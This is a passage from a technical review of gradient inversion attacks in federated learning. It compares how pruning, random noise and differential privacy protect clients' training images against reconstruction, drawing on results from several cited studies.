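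A diffusion model can also remove noise from the gradient instead of the image. In *Gradient Diffusion* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), the attacker builds a substitute model, runs other images through it and trains a diffusion model on the resulting gradients. The diffusion model then denoises the client's update, and an ordinary attack reconstructs the image from the result.

At a stated privacy budget of ε = 1, the best version of the gradient-cleaning attack scored 20.9 decibels on MNIST digits and 18.7 on CIFAR-100 photographs. At ε = 10, it scored 35.1 and 23.5. Zhu and colleagues' attack scored almost zero at ε = 1. But an older attack that trains its own generative network reached 18.2 decibels on CIFAR-100 at the same budget, only 0.5 less than the attack that cleans the gradient.

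The noise in these tests was mild. At ε = 2, the cosine similarity between the noisy and original gradients was 0.98 to 0.99 before cleaning, so the noise was about 13% to 21% as long as the gradient. Cleaning raised the similarity to between 0.99 and 1.

Gong and colleagues tested ARES against Laplace noise with a stated privacy budget of ε = 10. The image-quality score fell from 105 decibels to about 20, which is still high enough for a clear picture. They report that a smaller budget significantly reduced training accuracy.

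Yue and colleagues attacked Fed-CDP, the defence that clips and adds noise to each example's gradient, at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to −20 decibels. The noise is as long as the clipped gradient at 0 decibels and ten times as long at −20. The reconstructions worsened gradually as the noise increased, and some of the image's structure was still visible at −20 decibels. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round, accuracy had fallen severely by −20 decibels.

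The accepted version of their paper pairs these noise levels with privacy budgets from ε = 108 at −20 decibels to ε = 1.0 at 0 decibels. More noise means a smaller ε, so the budgets are probably listed in reverse order.

### How much comes from the attacker's image model?

A reconstruction combines information from the update with the attacker's prior knowledge. The single-neuron example lets us separate the two. Suppose the attacker knows the neuron's error and expects each input to follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Without any update, the best guess is 0.5 for every input, which scores 10.5 decibels on average error.

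| Noise σ | Update alone | Prior knowledge alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.0 dB | 10.5 dB | 15.6 dB |
| 0.3 | 4.4 dB | 10.5 dB | 11.4 dB |
| 1.0 | −6.0 dB | 10.5 dB | 10.6 dB |

At σ = 0.3, an attacker with prior knowledge scores seven decibels more than one without it. But the attacker with prior knowledge could have scored 10.5 decibels by guessing without the update, so the update added only 0.9 decibels. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the stronger attack has overcome the noise. Leakage is the improvement over guessing, and few studies measure it.

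Li and colleagues' attack scored between 11.1 and 11.2 decibels on faces under noise, clipping and pruning, and 11.5 in a preliminary test, apparently without a defence. Its ImageNet scores were also similar with and without a defence. These results are hard to interpret because either the defences left intact most of what the attack uses, or the attack takes little from the update beyond the label.

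The face reconstructions support the first explanation. The label gave only the person's gender, but the reconstructions also matched hairstyle, hair colour, skin colour, head position and background colour. The generator alone could not have supplied these details for a particular person, although it would sometimes match a common hair colour by chance. On ImageNet, a label such as a dog's breed determines much of the picture. One failed reconstruction left out a person who appeared with the dog.

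In a second version of their attack, Yue and colleagues used a generator to turn the blurry reconstruction into a sharp image of the same class. They then used an image-labelling network to tag the original and the reconstruction, and calculated the share of all tags that the two had in common.

For four example pictures, this share averaged 0.35 with the blurry reconstructions and 0.60 with the sharp ones. Sharp reconstructions and random pictures of the same class shared only 0.25 of their tags. The label therefore explains only part of the match, and the rest must come from the update. However, the generator lowered the average PSNR from 21.4 to 14.7 decibels because it invented plausible but wrong details. It also failed on complicated scenes and did not reveal people's identities.

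The diffusion results look different when similarly compared with guessing the average face. Bourne and Allison's figures imply that this guess scores about 11.3 decibels on the same collection of faces, although their images may differ in size and cropping. By that standard, Meng and colleagues did worse than guessing at a noise variance of 0.1, where they obtained 9.0 decibels. At a variance of 0.01 they obtained 15.0 decibels, almost four decibels better than guessing, so the update probably still leaked something.

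Meng and colleagues say that their attack needs no prior knowledge of the client's data. Without noise, it also worked on pictures other than faces, but less well. The small network's scores were 26.0 decibels for scenes and 27.4 for ImageNet, compared with 41.1 for faces. The researchers tested noisy updates only on faces, the kind of image the diffusion model was best suited to. The model may help the attack less when a client holds other kinds of image, such as medical scans.

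Guo and colleagues fed the attack random noise. A researcher could also give it an update from a different image with the same label and check whether the result resembled the original target any less. Without such a control, a strong image model can make leakage look worse than it is. A study may also miss leakage that a better-informed attacker could exploit if its image model is too weak. The control matters less for ARES, which uses no trained image model and produces near-perfect copies that could not come from guesswork.

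### Can more compression or noise restore the protection?

A client that compresses its updates can respond to stronger attacks by pruning more than 95% of the entries. Li, Wu and colleagues found very low similarity scores at pruning ratios of up to 99.8%, but these scores may partly reflect a weak attack. They used the attack of Geiping and colleagues, which failed against Yue and colleagues' client even without compression.

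An attacker who searches over compact descriptions of images also needs fewer surviving gradient entries. If 512 numbers describe an image well enough, the roughly 6,570 entries that survive 99.9% pruning in Melas-Kyriazi and Wang's network could determine 12 images instead of two. This is only a rough count, but it suggests that compression has to become heavier as image models improve, while a given level of compression still reduces accuracy by the same amount.

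Defenders can also combine compression with noise. Yue and colleagues cite *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, as evidence that combined defences can protect better than single ones.

In the single-neuron example, noise with σ = 0.1 leaves a total Fisher information of 100 about the four inputs. Also pruning the two smallest gradient entries halves this to 50, ignoring what the zeros reveal. The client could then reduce σ to 0.07, which would bring the total back to 100. But the combination would protect the two largest inputs less than the original noise did, because only the noise protects the entries that survive pruning. The attacker's error on those inputs would fall from 0.2 to 0.14.

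A client that uses random noise can respond to stronger attacks by adding more. Enough noise works against every attacker, because the bound of Chen and colleagues also applies to attackers with a trained image model. When Meng and colleagues raised the noise variance from 0.0001 to 0.1, the reconstruction went from a close copy to something worse than an average face.

Meng and colleagues still recovered faces at 24 decibels when the noise had a variance of 0.001. A variance of 0.01 gave much better protection, but it lowered accuracy by 6 to 31 points in the tests of Wei and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues. The networks and images differed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy a client would lose. Larger batches should reduce the noise needed, since a batch of eight lowered the diffusion attack's score to 12.1 decibels without any noise.

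Secure aggregation does not reliably give clients the protection of a larger batch if the server is malicious. Gong and colleagues had the server send a differently altered model to each of ten clients, which kept their contributions separate within the sum. The attack scored 54 decibels on 320 images. If all the clients had added noise, that noise would have stayed in the sum and obscured each client's contribution, so noise can protect clients even when secure aggregation does not.

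### Do the attacks refute differential privacy?

The differential privacy guarantee is a theorem, so a successful attack cannot disprove it. At ε = 1, leaving δ aside, an attacker's chance of reconstructing an example is at most about 2.7 times the chance of guessing it. Cleaning the update with a diffusion model does not raise this limit, because it is only post-processing. If an attack reliably recovers images at a stated ε = 1, the noise did not provide that guarantee for those images.

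The likely reason in Liu and colleagues' tests is how they set the noise. When gradients are clipped to length C and averaged over m examples, replacing one example can move the average by at most 2C/m. They use this as the sensitivity in the classical formula for Gaussian noise, with m set to the size of the smallest client's dataset. At ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, this gives σ ≈ 4.8C/m. In a network with 10,000 weights, the noise vector can be as short as they report only if m is at least about 2,300. That amount of noise may be correct for an average over 2,300 examples. But if the attacked gradient came from a single image, as is usual in such tests, replacing that image could move it by 2C, and the client would need m times as much noise.

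Li and colleagues' attack still produced a high-resolution image when gradients were clipped at C = 4 and noise of σ = 0.1 was added, a combination they describe as the defence used in local differential privacy. The noise multiplier is only 0.025, which gives ε ≈ 990 for a single release by the zCDP formula and so guarantees almost no protection.

The Fed-CDP test has a similar problem. At −20 decibels, the noise vector is ten times as long as the clipped gradient, whose length is at most C. Spread over 100,000 weights, the noise is at most 0.032C per entry. Unless Yue and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio differently, the same formula gives an ε of at least 650 for one release, far above the budgets they state. Wei and colleagues specified z = 6 for Fed-CDP, which is about 190 times as much noise.

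The theorem therefore still holds under these attacks, but the accuracy results count against using it in practice. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell severely at noise levels that were probably far too low for a meaningful guarantee. This is hard to reconcile with the 63.3% accuracy that Wei and colleagues reported for Fed-CDP on CIFAR-10 with z = 6. Averaging over more clients or larger batches would help, but a client in a small federation may have to choose between a useful model and a small ε.

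Yue and colleagues also conjecture that, without a guarantee for the attributes of the data, some attack will always succeed unless the update carries almost no information about those attributes. This is too strong if success means recovering the image. An update that revealed only whether a photograph was taken indoors would carry some information, but not enough to reconstruct 49,152 pixel values. Bourne and Allison and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues give bounds on how accurately an attacker can reconstruct an image from a given amount of information.

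The conjecture is more convincing for attributes that many examples share. Example-level privacy hides the effect of one photograph, but if all 500 of a client's photographs show the same person, removing one hardly changes what the update reveals about that person's face. Hiding the face requires client-level privacy, with enough noise to mask the effect of the client's whole dataset.

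## Which defence gives the best balance of privacy and accuracy

Any defence can be made to look safer than another by perturbing the update more. For a fair comparison, a researcher first sets the strength of each defence so that they all cost the model the same utility, then attacks each one with whatever attack works best against it. Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*. Among defences D with the same loss of utility, the best is the one with the highest score

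S_D = the smallest reconstruction error that any of the tested attacks achieves against D.

(The paper's formula takes a maximum over the attacks, but its results use the smallest error, which belongs to the strongest attack.)

Both steps matter in the single-neuron example, where noise with σ = 0.1 seemed to protect better than 40% magnitude pruning but also changed the update more. If the client lowers σ to 0.07, both defences change the update by the same amount, and the reconstructions score almost the same, at 16.0 decibels for pruning and 15.8 for noise. A better attack, which uses the fact that the inputs lie between 0 and 1, raises the score to only about 16.8 decibels against noise but, with some luck, to 20 against pruning.

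Few experiments take both steps. Even the original table of Zhu and colleagues gave no accuracy for pruning.

### Pruning against noise on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They attacked 50 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 2, 4 and 8, using a ResNet-18 that they had trained for one epoch. They tried four attacks on every defence, and gave the attacker the batch normalisation statistics:

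- The attack of Geiping and colleagues, which leaves the model unchanged.
- Their own attack, which needs a layer of 16,384 neurons near the end of the network, most of them with random weights. The server works out the signals entering this layer, then looks for images that would produce both those signals and the observed gradient.
- The cocktail party attack, which recovers the same signals by separating mixed sources.
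- Robbing the Fed, in which a malicious server adds a layer built to capture individual images.

The table gives the results for batches of four. The error is the root mean squared error. Training loss measures utility, and a lower loss is better.

| Defence | Training loss | Error, attack of Geiping and colleagues | Error, best of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, C = 4 | 0.353 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
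| Random pruning, 90% | 0.460 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Magnitude pruning, 70% | 0.561 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Magnitude pruning, 90% | 0.505 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Magnitude pruning, 99% | 0.935 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 0.527 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.551 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 1.764 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

These errors cover a narrow range. Without a defence, the attack of Liu and colleagues had an error of about 0.15. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker who guessed the dataset's average colour for every pixel would have an error of about 0.25. The attack therefore failed completely at an error of 0.27 but recovered something at 0.19.

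At a similar training loss, 90% magnitude pruning stopped all four attacks, but noise with σ = 0.01 did not. Stronger noise also gave a worse balance than pruning. At σ = 0.1, the best attack still had an error of 0.22, and the training loss had risen to 1.764, not far below the 2.30 that a model would get by assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

The two defences have even closer training losses at the other batch sizes. For batches of two, the loss was 0.763 with 90% pruning and 0.769 with σ = 0.01, and the best-attack errors were 0.26 and 0.22. For batches of eight, the losses were 0.344 and 0.343, and the errors were 0.29 and 0.16. Liu and colleagues conclude that magnitude pruning is the strongest of the defences they tested.

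### How far the result can be trusted

The result depends heavily on whether the server tampers with the model. Against noise with σ = 0.1, the error of 0.22 comes from Robbing the Fed, which relies on such tampering. The next best attack had an error of 0.25, no better than guessing. Light noise hardly affects Robbing the Fed, whose error was 0.18 when the client only clipped its gradients and 0.19 with σ = 0.01, but 0.39 with 90% pruning. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern with their malicious server.

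The cocktail party attack and the attack by Liu and colleagues also need small changes to the model. Only the attack by Geiping and colleagues works on an unchanged model, and its errors were 0.29 against 90% pruning and 0.31 against noise with σ = 0.01. Both are worse than guessing, so the experiment doesn't show which defence protects better against an honest-but-curious server.

Noise might even be the better defence in that case. At σ = 0.001, the attack of Geiping and colleagues already failed at every batch size. Noise at this level gave a training loss of 0.445 for batches of two, compared with 0.763 for 90% pruning. But the attack of Liu and colleagues reduced the error to between 0.17 and 0.19 at the same noise level. Either the older attack was too weak to exploit the information in the update, or the extra layer exposed that information.

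The measure of utility is also rough. Liu and colleagues report the final training loss, not the test accuracy, and the loss doesn't rise steadily as a defence gets stronger. For batches of four, it was higher with 70% pruning than with 90%. Random pruning gave a loss of 0.552 at a ratio of 30% and 0.275 at 70%. Small differences in loss could therefore be chance, although the damage at σ = 0.1 is far too large to be.

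Finally, the experiment did not include differentially private training. Liu and colleagues tested clipping and noise separately, and combined them only in their theory.

### Bounds for a two-layer network

That theory covers a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and random weights. Each input has d values, and a batch holds B inputs. For each defence, Liu and colleagues look for an upper bound on the error of a known attack and a lower bound on the worst-case error of any attack. A low upper bound proves that the defence leaks, and a high lower bound proves that it protects. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

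| Defence | Known attack errs by at most | Any attack errs by at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | B√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Noise of size σ₀ | (B + σ₀)√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Clipping | B√(d/m) | σk√(d/m) |
| Clipping and noise | (B + σ₀k)√(d/m) | σk√(d/m) |
| Dropping a share p of neurons at random | B√(d/((1 − p)m)) | σ√(d/((1 − p)m)) |
| Magnitude pruning | Unknown | σ√(d/((1 − p̂)m)) |

Here k is the length of the gradient divided by C, or 1 if the gradient is shorter than C, and p̂ is the pruned entries' share of the gradient's squared sensitivity to the inputs. The lower bounds assume that what the server receives always contains some Gaussian noise of size σ.

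Clipping shrinks the gradient, which makes noise added afterwards more effective. If a gradient is five times as long as the clipping threshold C, clipping makes the same noise five times as large relative to the gradient. The noise also obscures the useful part of the gradient five times as much, so the bound doesn't show that the client gains anything overall.

The entry for magnitude pruning is missing because Liu and colleagues could not prove that their attack works on a pruned gradient. The proof needs the weights behind the surviving entries to follow a Gaussian distribution, which they no longer do after pruning by size. Liu and colleagues take the missing entry as a sign that pruning defends better, but a different attack might still succeed.

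Pruning adds little to the protection guaranteed by the lower bound. In this network, the first-layer gradients are the smallest, so pruning removes them first. Liu and colleagues note that p̂ stays small until the pruning ratio reaches d/(d + 1), which is 99.8% for 512 inputs. The bound also falls to zero as σ does, so it guarantees no protection for pruning without noise.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* compares the defences by two conditions, one for training and one for safety. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, it proves that pruned training ends at the same loss as ordinary training, while fixed noise leaves a gap. For safety, it proves that a reconstruction must differ from the true input by at least

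‖φ(g) − g‖ / L,

where φ(g) is the altered gradient and L limits how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. By this measure, heavy noise is safe and light pruning is not. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, pruning 90% of them moves the gradient by about 75% of its length, and noise can move it by any amount.

The bound applies only to attacks that ignore the defence, because the safety condition assumes that the attacker treats the altered gradient as the true one and returns an input that would produce it exactly. An attacker who accounts for the defence can recover the input more accurately. In the single-neuron example, the attacker does this by using division to undo the effect of clipping.

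### Noise ahead on handwritten characters

Dimitrov and colleagues reached the opposite ranking in an appendix to their paper on federated averaging. They used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Each client trained on 50 images for 10 epochs in batches of five, or 100 local steps. They set the strength of each defence so that test accuracy after 250 rounds, with ten clients per round, fell by about one or four points. They attacked updates from the first round, assuming the attacker knew the number of images in each class.

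| Defence | Test accuracy | Images recovered | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.09% | 65.5% | 21.5 dB |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 68.91% | 48.0% | 20.2 dB |
| Laplace noise, 0.01 | 68.88% | 38.9% | 19.4 dB |
| Random pruning, 20% | 68.84% | 51.5% | 20.4 dB |
| Gaussian noise, 0.03 | 66.14% | 17.2% | 16.8 dB |
| Laplace noise, 0.02 | 65.94% | 19.0% | 17.0 dB |
| Random pruning, 50% | 66.62% | 27.6% | 18.7 dB |

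Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that noise gives the better trade-off, and that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03 gives the best of all.

Gaussian noise's advantage over pruning shrinks when the two are compared at equal accuracy. At the stronger settings, the share of images the attacker recovered was 10.4 percentage points lower with Gaussian noise than with pruning, but the noise also reduced the model's accuracy by half a point more. Based on a straight line between the two Gaussian settings, noise would leak an estimated 22.5% of the images at the same accuracy as 50% pruning, which halves the gap to about five points. At the weaker settings, the same calculation gives a gap of about four points. The paper reports one accuracy figure per setting, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the remaining gap.

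How well a defence appears to work also depends on the attack used to test it. Dimitrov and colleagues also ran an older attack that treats the whole update as a single gradient. It recovered 8.3% of the images without a defence and 10.2% after 50% pruning, so a researcher who used only that attack would have concluded that pruning slightly increases leakage. With a simplified version of their own attack, which uses one set of dummy images for all epochs, noise at σ = 0.03 looked far better than pruning, with 2.8% of images recovered against 18.3%. The full attack recovered 17.2% with noise and 27.6% with pruning, so noise protected fewer images than the simplified attack suggested.

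### Why the two studies disagree

Dimitrov and colleagues pruned at random, whereas Liu and colleagues got good results from pruning by magnitude. This difference alone explains much of the conflict between their findings, because random pruning reduces accuracy more at the same ratio. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points when Dimitrov and colleagues removed half of the entries, while Xue and colleagues, using error feedback, removed the smallest 80% with almost no loss.

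Liu and colleagues also tested random pruning, which they call gradient dropout, so their results can show how much each difference matters. The comparison below uses batches of four and starts from the conditions Dimitrov and colleagues used.

1. With an honest-but-curious server and random pruning, noise wins clearly. The error was 0.22 with 90% random pruning, the same as with clipping alone, and 0.31 with σ = 0.001. The training losses were similar, at 0.460 and 0.527.
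2. Switching to magnitude pruning removes most of the gap. At 90%, the error rises to 0.29 and the training loss is 0.505.
3. Letting the server alter the model puts magnitude pruning ahead. The best attack has an error of 0.27 against 90% pruning and 0.19 against σ = 0.001.

The two studies therefore agree where their conditions overlap. Noise protects better than random pruning against an honest-but-curious server, but worse than magnitude pruning against a server that plants extra layers in the model.

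The remaining differences mostly make noise less harmful to accuracy in Dimitrov and colleagues' experiments. Their network has about 528,000 weights, so noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 7. The same σ gives a length of about 33 over the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18. They also averaged the updates of ten clients in each round, which reduces the noise in the average to about a third. Liu and colleagues trained a single model, without other clients to average out the noise.

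The effect of the 100 local steps is harder to judge, because neither study varied the number of steps together with the defence. The steps did weaken the attack overall, as the recovery rate was 65.5% even without a defence. The studies also measured utility differently. Dimitrov and colleagues measured test accuracy, the better measure, while Liu and colleagues used stronger attacks and a more realistic kind of pruning.

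### Pruning and noise as baselines

Papers that propose a new defence usually compare it with pruning and noise, so they also provide evidence on these two older methods. Four such papers date from 2025 and 2026. *CENSOR* replaces the gradient with one at right angles to it. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025; published at NDSS in February 2026) approximates each layer's gradient by a product of thinner matrices. *A Unified Control Framework* adds noise at right angles to the gradient, in proportion to the gradient's length. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), clients share a second network that generates the main network's weights.

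The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions, where lower means better protection, followed by test accuracy where reported for these defences. For studies with several attacks, it shows the result of the most effective attack against each defence.

| Study and data | Attack | No defence | Magnitude pruning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CENSOR*, ImageNet | Best of five | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.27 (σ = 0.1) |
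| *CENSOR*, CIFAR-10 | Best of five | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 (σ = 0.1) |
| Luo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Geiping and colleagues, adapted to pruning | 0.84 | 0.69 (90%) | 0.25 (scale 0.03) |
| Luo and colleagues, EMNIST | Geiping and colleagues, adapted to pruning | 0.95 | 0.96 (90%) | 0.54 (scale 0.03) |
| *A Unified Control Framework*, CIFAR-10 | Best of five | 0.99; 91.2% | 0.85; 89.7% (90%) | 0.29; 85.1% (σ = 0.004) |
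| *A Unified Control Framework*, chest X-rays | Best of five | 0.95; 91.2% | 0.36; 86.1% | 0.28; 85.0% (σ = 0.004) |
| Guo, Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.64; 70.0% | Not tested | 0.28; 52.2% (ε = 4) |
| Guo, Huang and colleagues, EMNIST | Geiping and colleagues | 0.89; 72.8% | Not tested | 0.19; 71.2% (ε = 4) |

Researchers who propose a defence have little reason to find the best settings for its rivals, and in each of these works the new method performs best overall. The results for OUTPOST show how much settings can matter. Wang and colleagues, who designed it, and Luo and colleagues both found its accuracy close to that of undefended training, but in *A Unified Control Framework* it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 61.7%. Poorly chosen settings could also have affected the results for pruning and noise, though both methods are simpler to set up.

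### An attack that allows for pruning

Luo and colleagues changed the attack in a way that favours noise over pruning in their comparison. Their server prunes the dummy gradient to match the update, as the generator attack of Li and colleagues did, but without an image generator. On MNIST digits with 90% magnitude pruning, this raised the reconstruction score from 12.9 to 36.1 decibels. Dual pruning, which also removes the largest entries, did no better, with the score rising from 9.7 to 35.6 decibels.

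This casts serious doubt on the result of Liu and colleagues, whose description of their attacks mentions no such step. An error of 0.27 against 90% pruning corresponds to about 11 decibels, close to what Luo and colleagues saw before they adapted the attack. Adapting the attack might help less in Liu and colleagues' setting, which used photographs in batches of four. On single CIFAR-10 photographs, 90% pruning still reduced the adapted attack's SSIM from 0.84 to 0.69.

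Noise leaves no visible pattern for an attacker to copy. Luo and colleagues argue that averaging over many simulated draws, which attackers sometimes use to deal with randomness, doesn't help here because it can't reveal the particular noise values the client drew. They also trained a network to turn noisy gradients back into images, using data from the same distribution as the client's. Against Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.1, its reconstructions reached 15.9 decibels and an SSIM of 0.25.

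That protection came with a large loss of accuracy. Luo and colleagues give exact accuracies only for a spoken-command recognition task, where the undefended model reached 78.0%. Gaussian noise reduced this to 53.5% and Laplace noise to 51.0%, even though each round averaged the updates of 48 clients. They call these defences differential privacy but state a fixed noise scale and no privacy budget, so the results belong with random noise. Noise also made local training two to three times slower on two small Nvidia boards, which are slow at generating random numbers. On a Raspberry Pi, where training took much longer, none of the defences added much time.

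### When the ranking turns on one attack

*CENSOR* tested single images on an untrained ResNet-18, with five attacks on each of three datasets. Noise with σ = 0.1 gave a lower SSIM than pruning in 12 of the 15 combinations, and on all three datasets when each defence faced its strongest attack. But each score is an average over only ten images, and in 11 combinations the pruned gradient produced a better reconstruction than the full one. Pruning can't add information, since a server with the full gradient could prune it itself, so the scores must partly reflect how well the attack's search happened to go. *CENSOR* reports no accuracy for its baselines, and σ = 0.1 is the level that nearly ruined training for Liu and colleagues.

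In the CIFAR-10 results in *A Unified Control Framework*, the ranking of magnitude pruning at 90% and noise with σ = 0.004 depends on a single attack. Pruning kept 4.6 points more accuracy and leaked less under four of the five attacks. The exception was CI-Net, which uses a generative network to produce the images and reached an SSIM of 0.85 against pruning and 0.29 against noise. Weaker noise, with σ = 0.001, leaked more than pruning under all five attacks and also gave lower accuracy, at 87.1%.

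On chest X-rays, CI-Net was again the strongest attack on pruning, but its SSIM was only 0.36. Pruning and noise also had similar accuracy, at 86.1% and 85.0%, so neither has a clear advantage.

These tests used networks with sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier. In the same experiment, Gradient Dropout, Sotthiwat and colleagues' defence that replaces some gradient entries with noise, gave better privacy and accuracy than noise alone. It reached 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and no attack scored above 0.22 against it. A client that doesn't need a formal privacy guarantee may therefore do better by combining pruning and noise than by using either alone.

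*A Unified Control Framework* labels its noise DP-SGD but gives no ε. Its theorems treat σ as the noise multiplier. If the experiments do the same, the noise on each gradient entry has a standard deviation of 0.4% of the clipping bound, and the zCDP formula gives an ε of about 32,000 for a single release at δ = 0.00001. Across 11 million weights, the noise vector would still be about 13 times as long as a clipped gradient, which explains how it can defeat a search-based attack while providing almost no formal privacy guarantee.

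### What a stated privacy budget costs

Of the four research groups, only Guo, Huang and colleagues state a privacy budget. They tested three differentially private methods at ε = 4, with 20 clients that each held data mostly from a few classes.

| Method | EMNIST: accuracy | EMNIST: PSNR | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (FedAvg) | 72.8% | 32.6 dB | 70.0% | 16.2 dB |
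| DP-FedAvg | 35.1% | 7.7 dB | 29.1% | 7.9 dB |
| CENTAUR | 68.8% | 9.5 dB | 50.9% | 9.8 dB |
| PPSGD | 71.2% | 9.7 dB | 52.2% | 9.7 dB |

DP-FedAvg, CENTAUR and PPSGD all stopped the attack of Geiping and colleagues, but their accuracy differed widely. DP-FedAvg, which adds clipping and noise to federated averaging, lost about 40 points on both EMNIST and CIFAR-10. CENTAUR and PPSGD let each client keep a personal part of the model, which suits clients with different classes. PPSGD lost only 1.6 points on EMNIST but 17.9 on CIFAR-10. How a system uses differential privacy can therefore matter as much as the privacy budget.

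Using more clients did not clearly reduce the accuracy lost with PPSGD. With 100 clients, 30 of them in each round, PPSGD reached 71.2% accuracy on EMNIST and 53.9% on CIFAR-10. Undefended accuracy rose to 78.9% and 76.2%, so the gap grew on both datasets. Averaging the updates of 30 clients instead of 20 removes only a little more noise, and each client has fewer CIFAR-10 examples when the dataset is split among 100 clients instead of 20.

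These losses on CIFAR-10 are much larger than the four-point loss Wei and colleagues reported for per-example noise. The two studies differ in the number of clients, the network and whose data the budget protects, so their results don't give a single figure for the accuracy lost to differential privacy.

The test also can't show how little noise would have been enough, because Guo, Huang and colleagues tried only ε = 4, and the attack failed by a wide margin. The reconstruction bounds of Bourne and Allison suggest that a larger ε would still protect photographs from close reconstruction and would reduce accuracy less. The comparison includes neither pruning nor unclipped noise, so it doesn't show whether either would have stopped the same attack with less loss of accuracy.

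### Rankings that recur

Across these studies, pruning usually reduces accuracy less than noise strong enough to stop the best attacks. This pattern appears in the training losses reported by Liu and colleagues, the accuracies reported by Xue and colleagues, and both datasets for which *A Unified Control Framework* reports accuracy. Random pruning is the exception. In tests by Dimitrov and colleagues, it reduced accuracy about as much as noise did and gave slightly less protection.

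Gradients with sufficiently strong noise usually leak less than pruned gradients when the attacker follows the protocol but adapts the attack to the defence. Luo and colleagues found this in image tests with an adapted attack, and it also holds for the strongest attacks in *CENSOR* and *A Unified Control Framework*. Noise also leaked less when Luo and colleagues ran the attack of Yue and colleagues on batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, with an SSIM of 0.51 without a defence, 0.43 with pruning and 0.26 with Gaussian noise.

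The ranking of the defences reverses when the server plants extra layers in the model, at least for the attacks that Liu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues tried. A client that can check the model's structure before training can refuse such layers, so it has less reason to prefer pruning.

The type of data can also change the ranking. Luo and colleagues found that pruning raised reconstruction error more than Gaussian noise did on both motion-sensor recordings and speech, even though their attack accounted for the pruned entries. On motion-sensor recordings, the error was 0.195 without a defence, 0.220 with Gaussian noise and 0.293 with pruning. On speech, the errors were 0.098, 0.129 and 0.164 respectively.

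The choice of leakage measure can change which defence looks better. When Luo and colleagues attacked a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, PSNR favoured pruning (10.0 decibels, against 11.7 with Gaussian noise). SSIM (0.32 with pruning and 0.28 with noise) and perceptual error (0.56 and 0.66) both favoured noise. The undefended model scored 11.5 decibels, slightly below the noisy one, so PSNR was a poor guide to what the attacker could see on that network.
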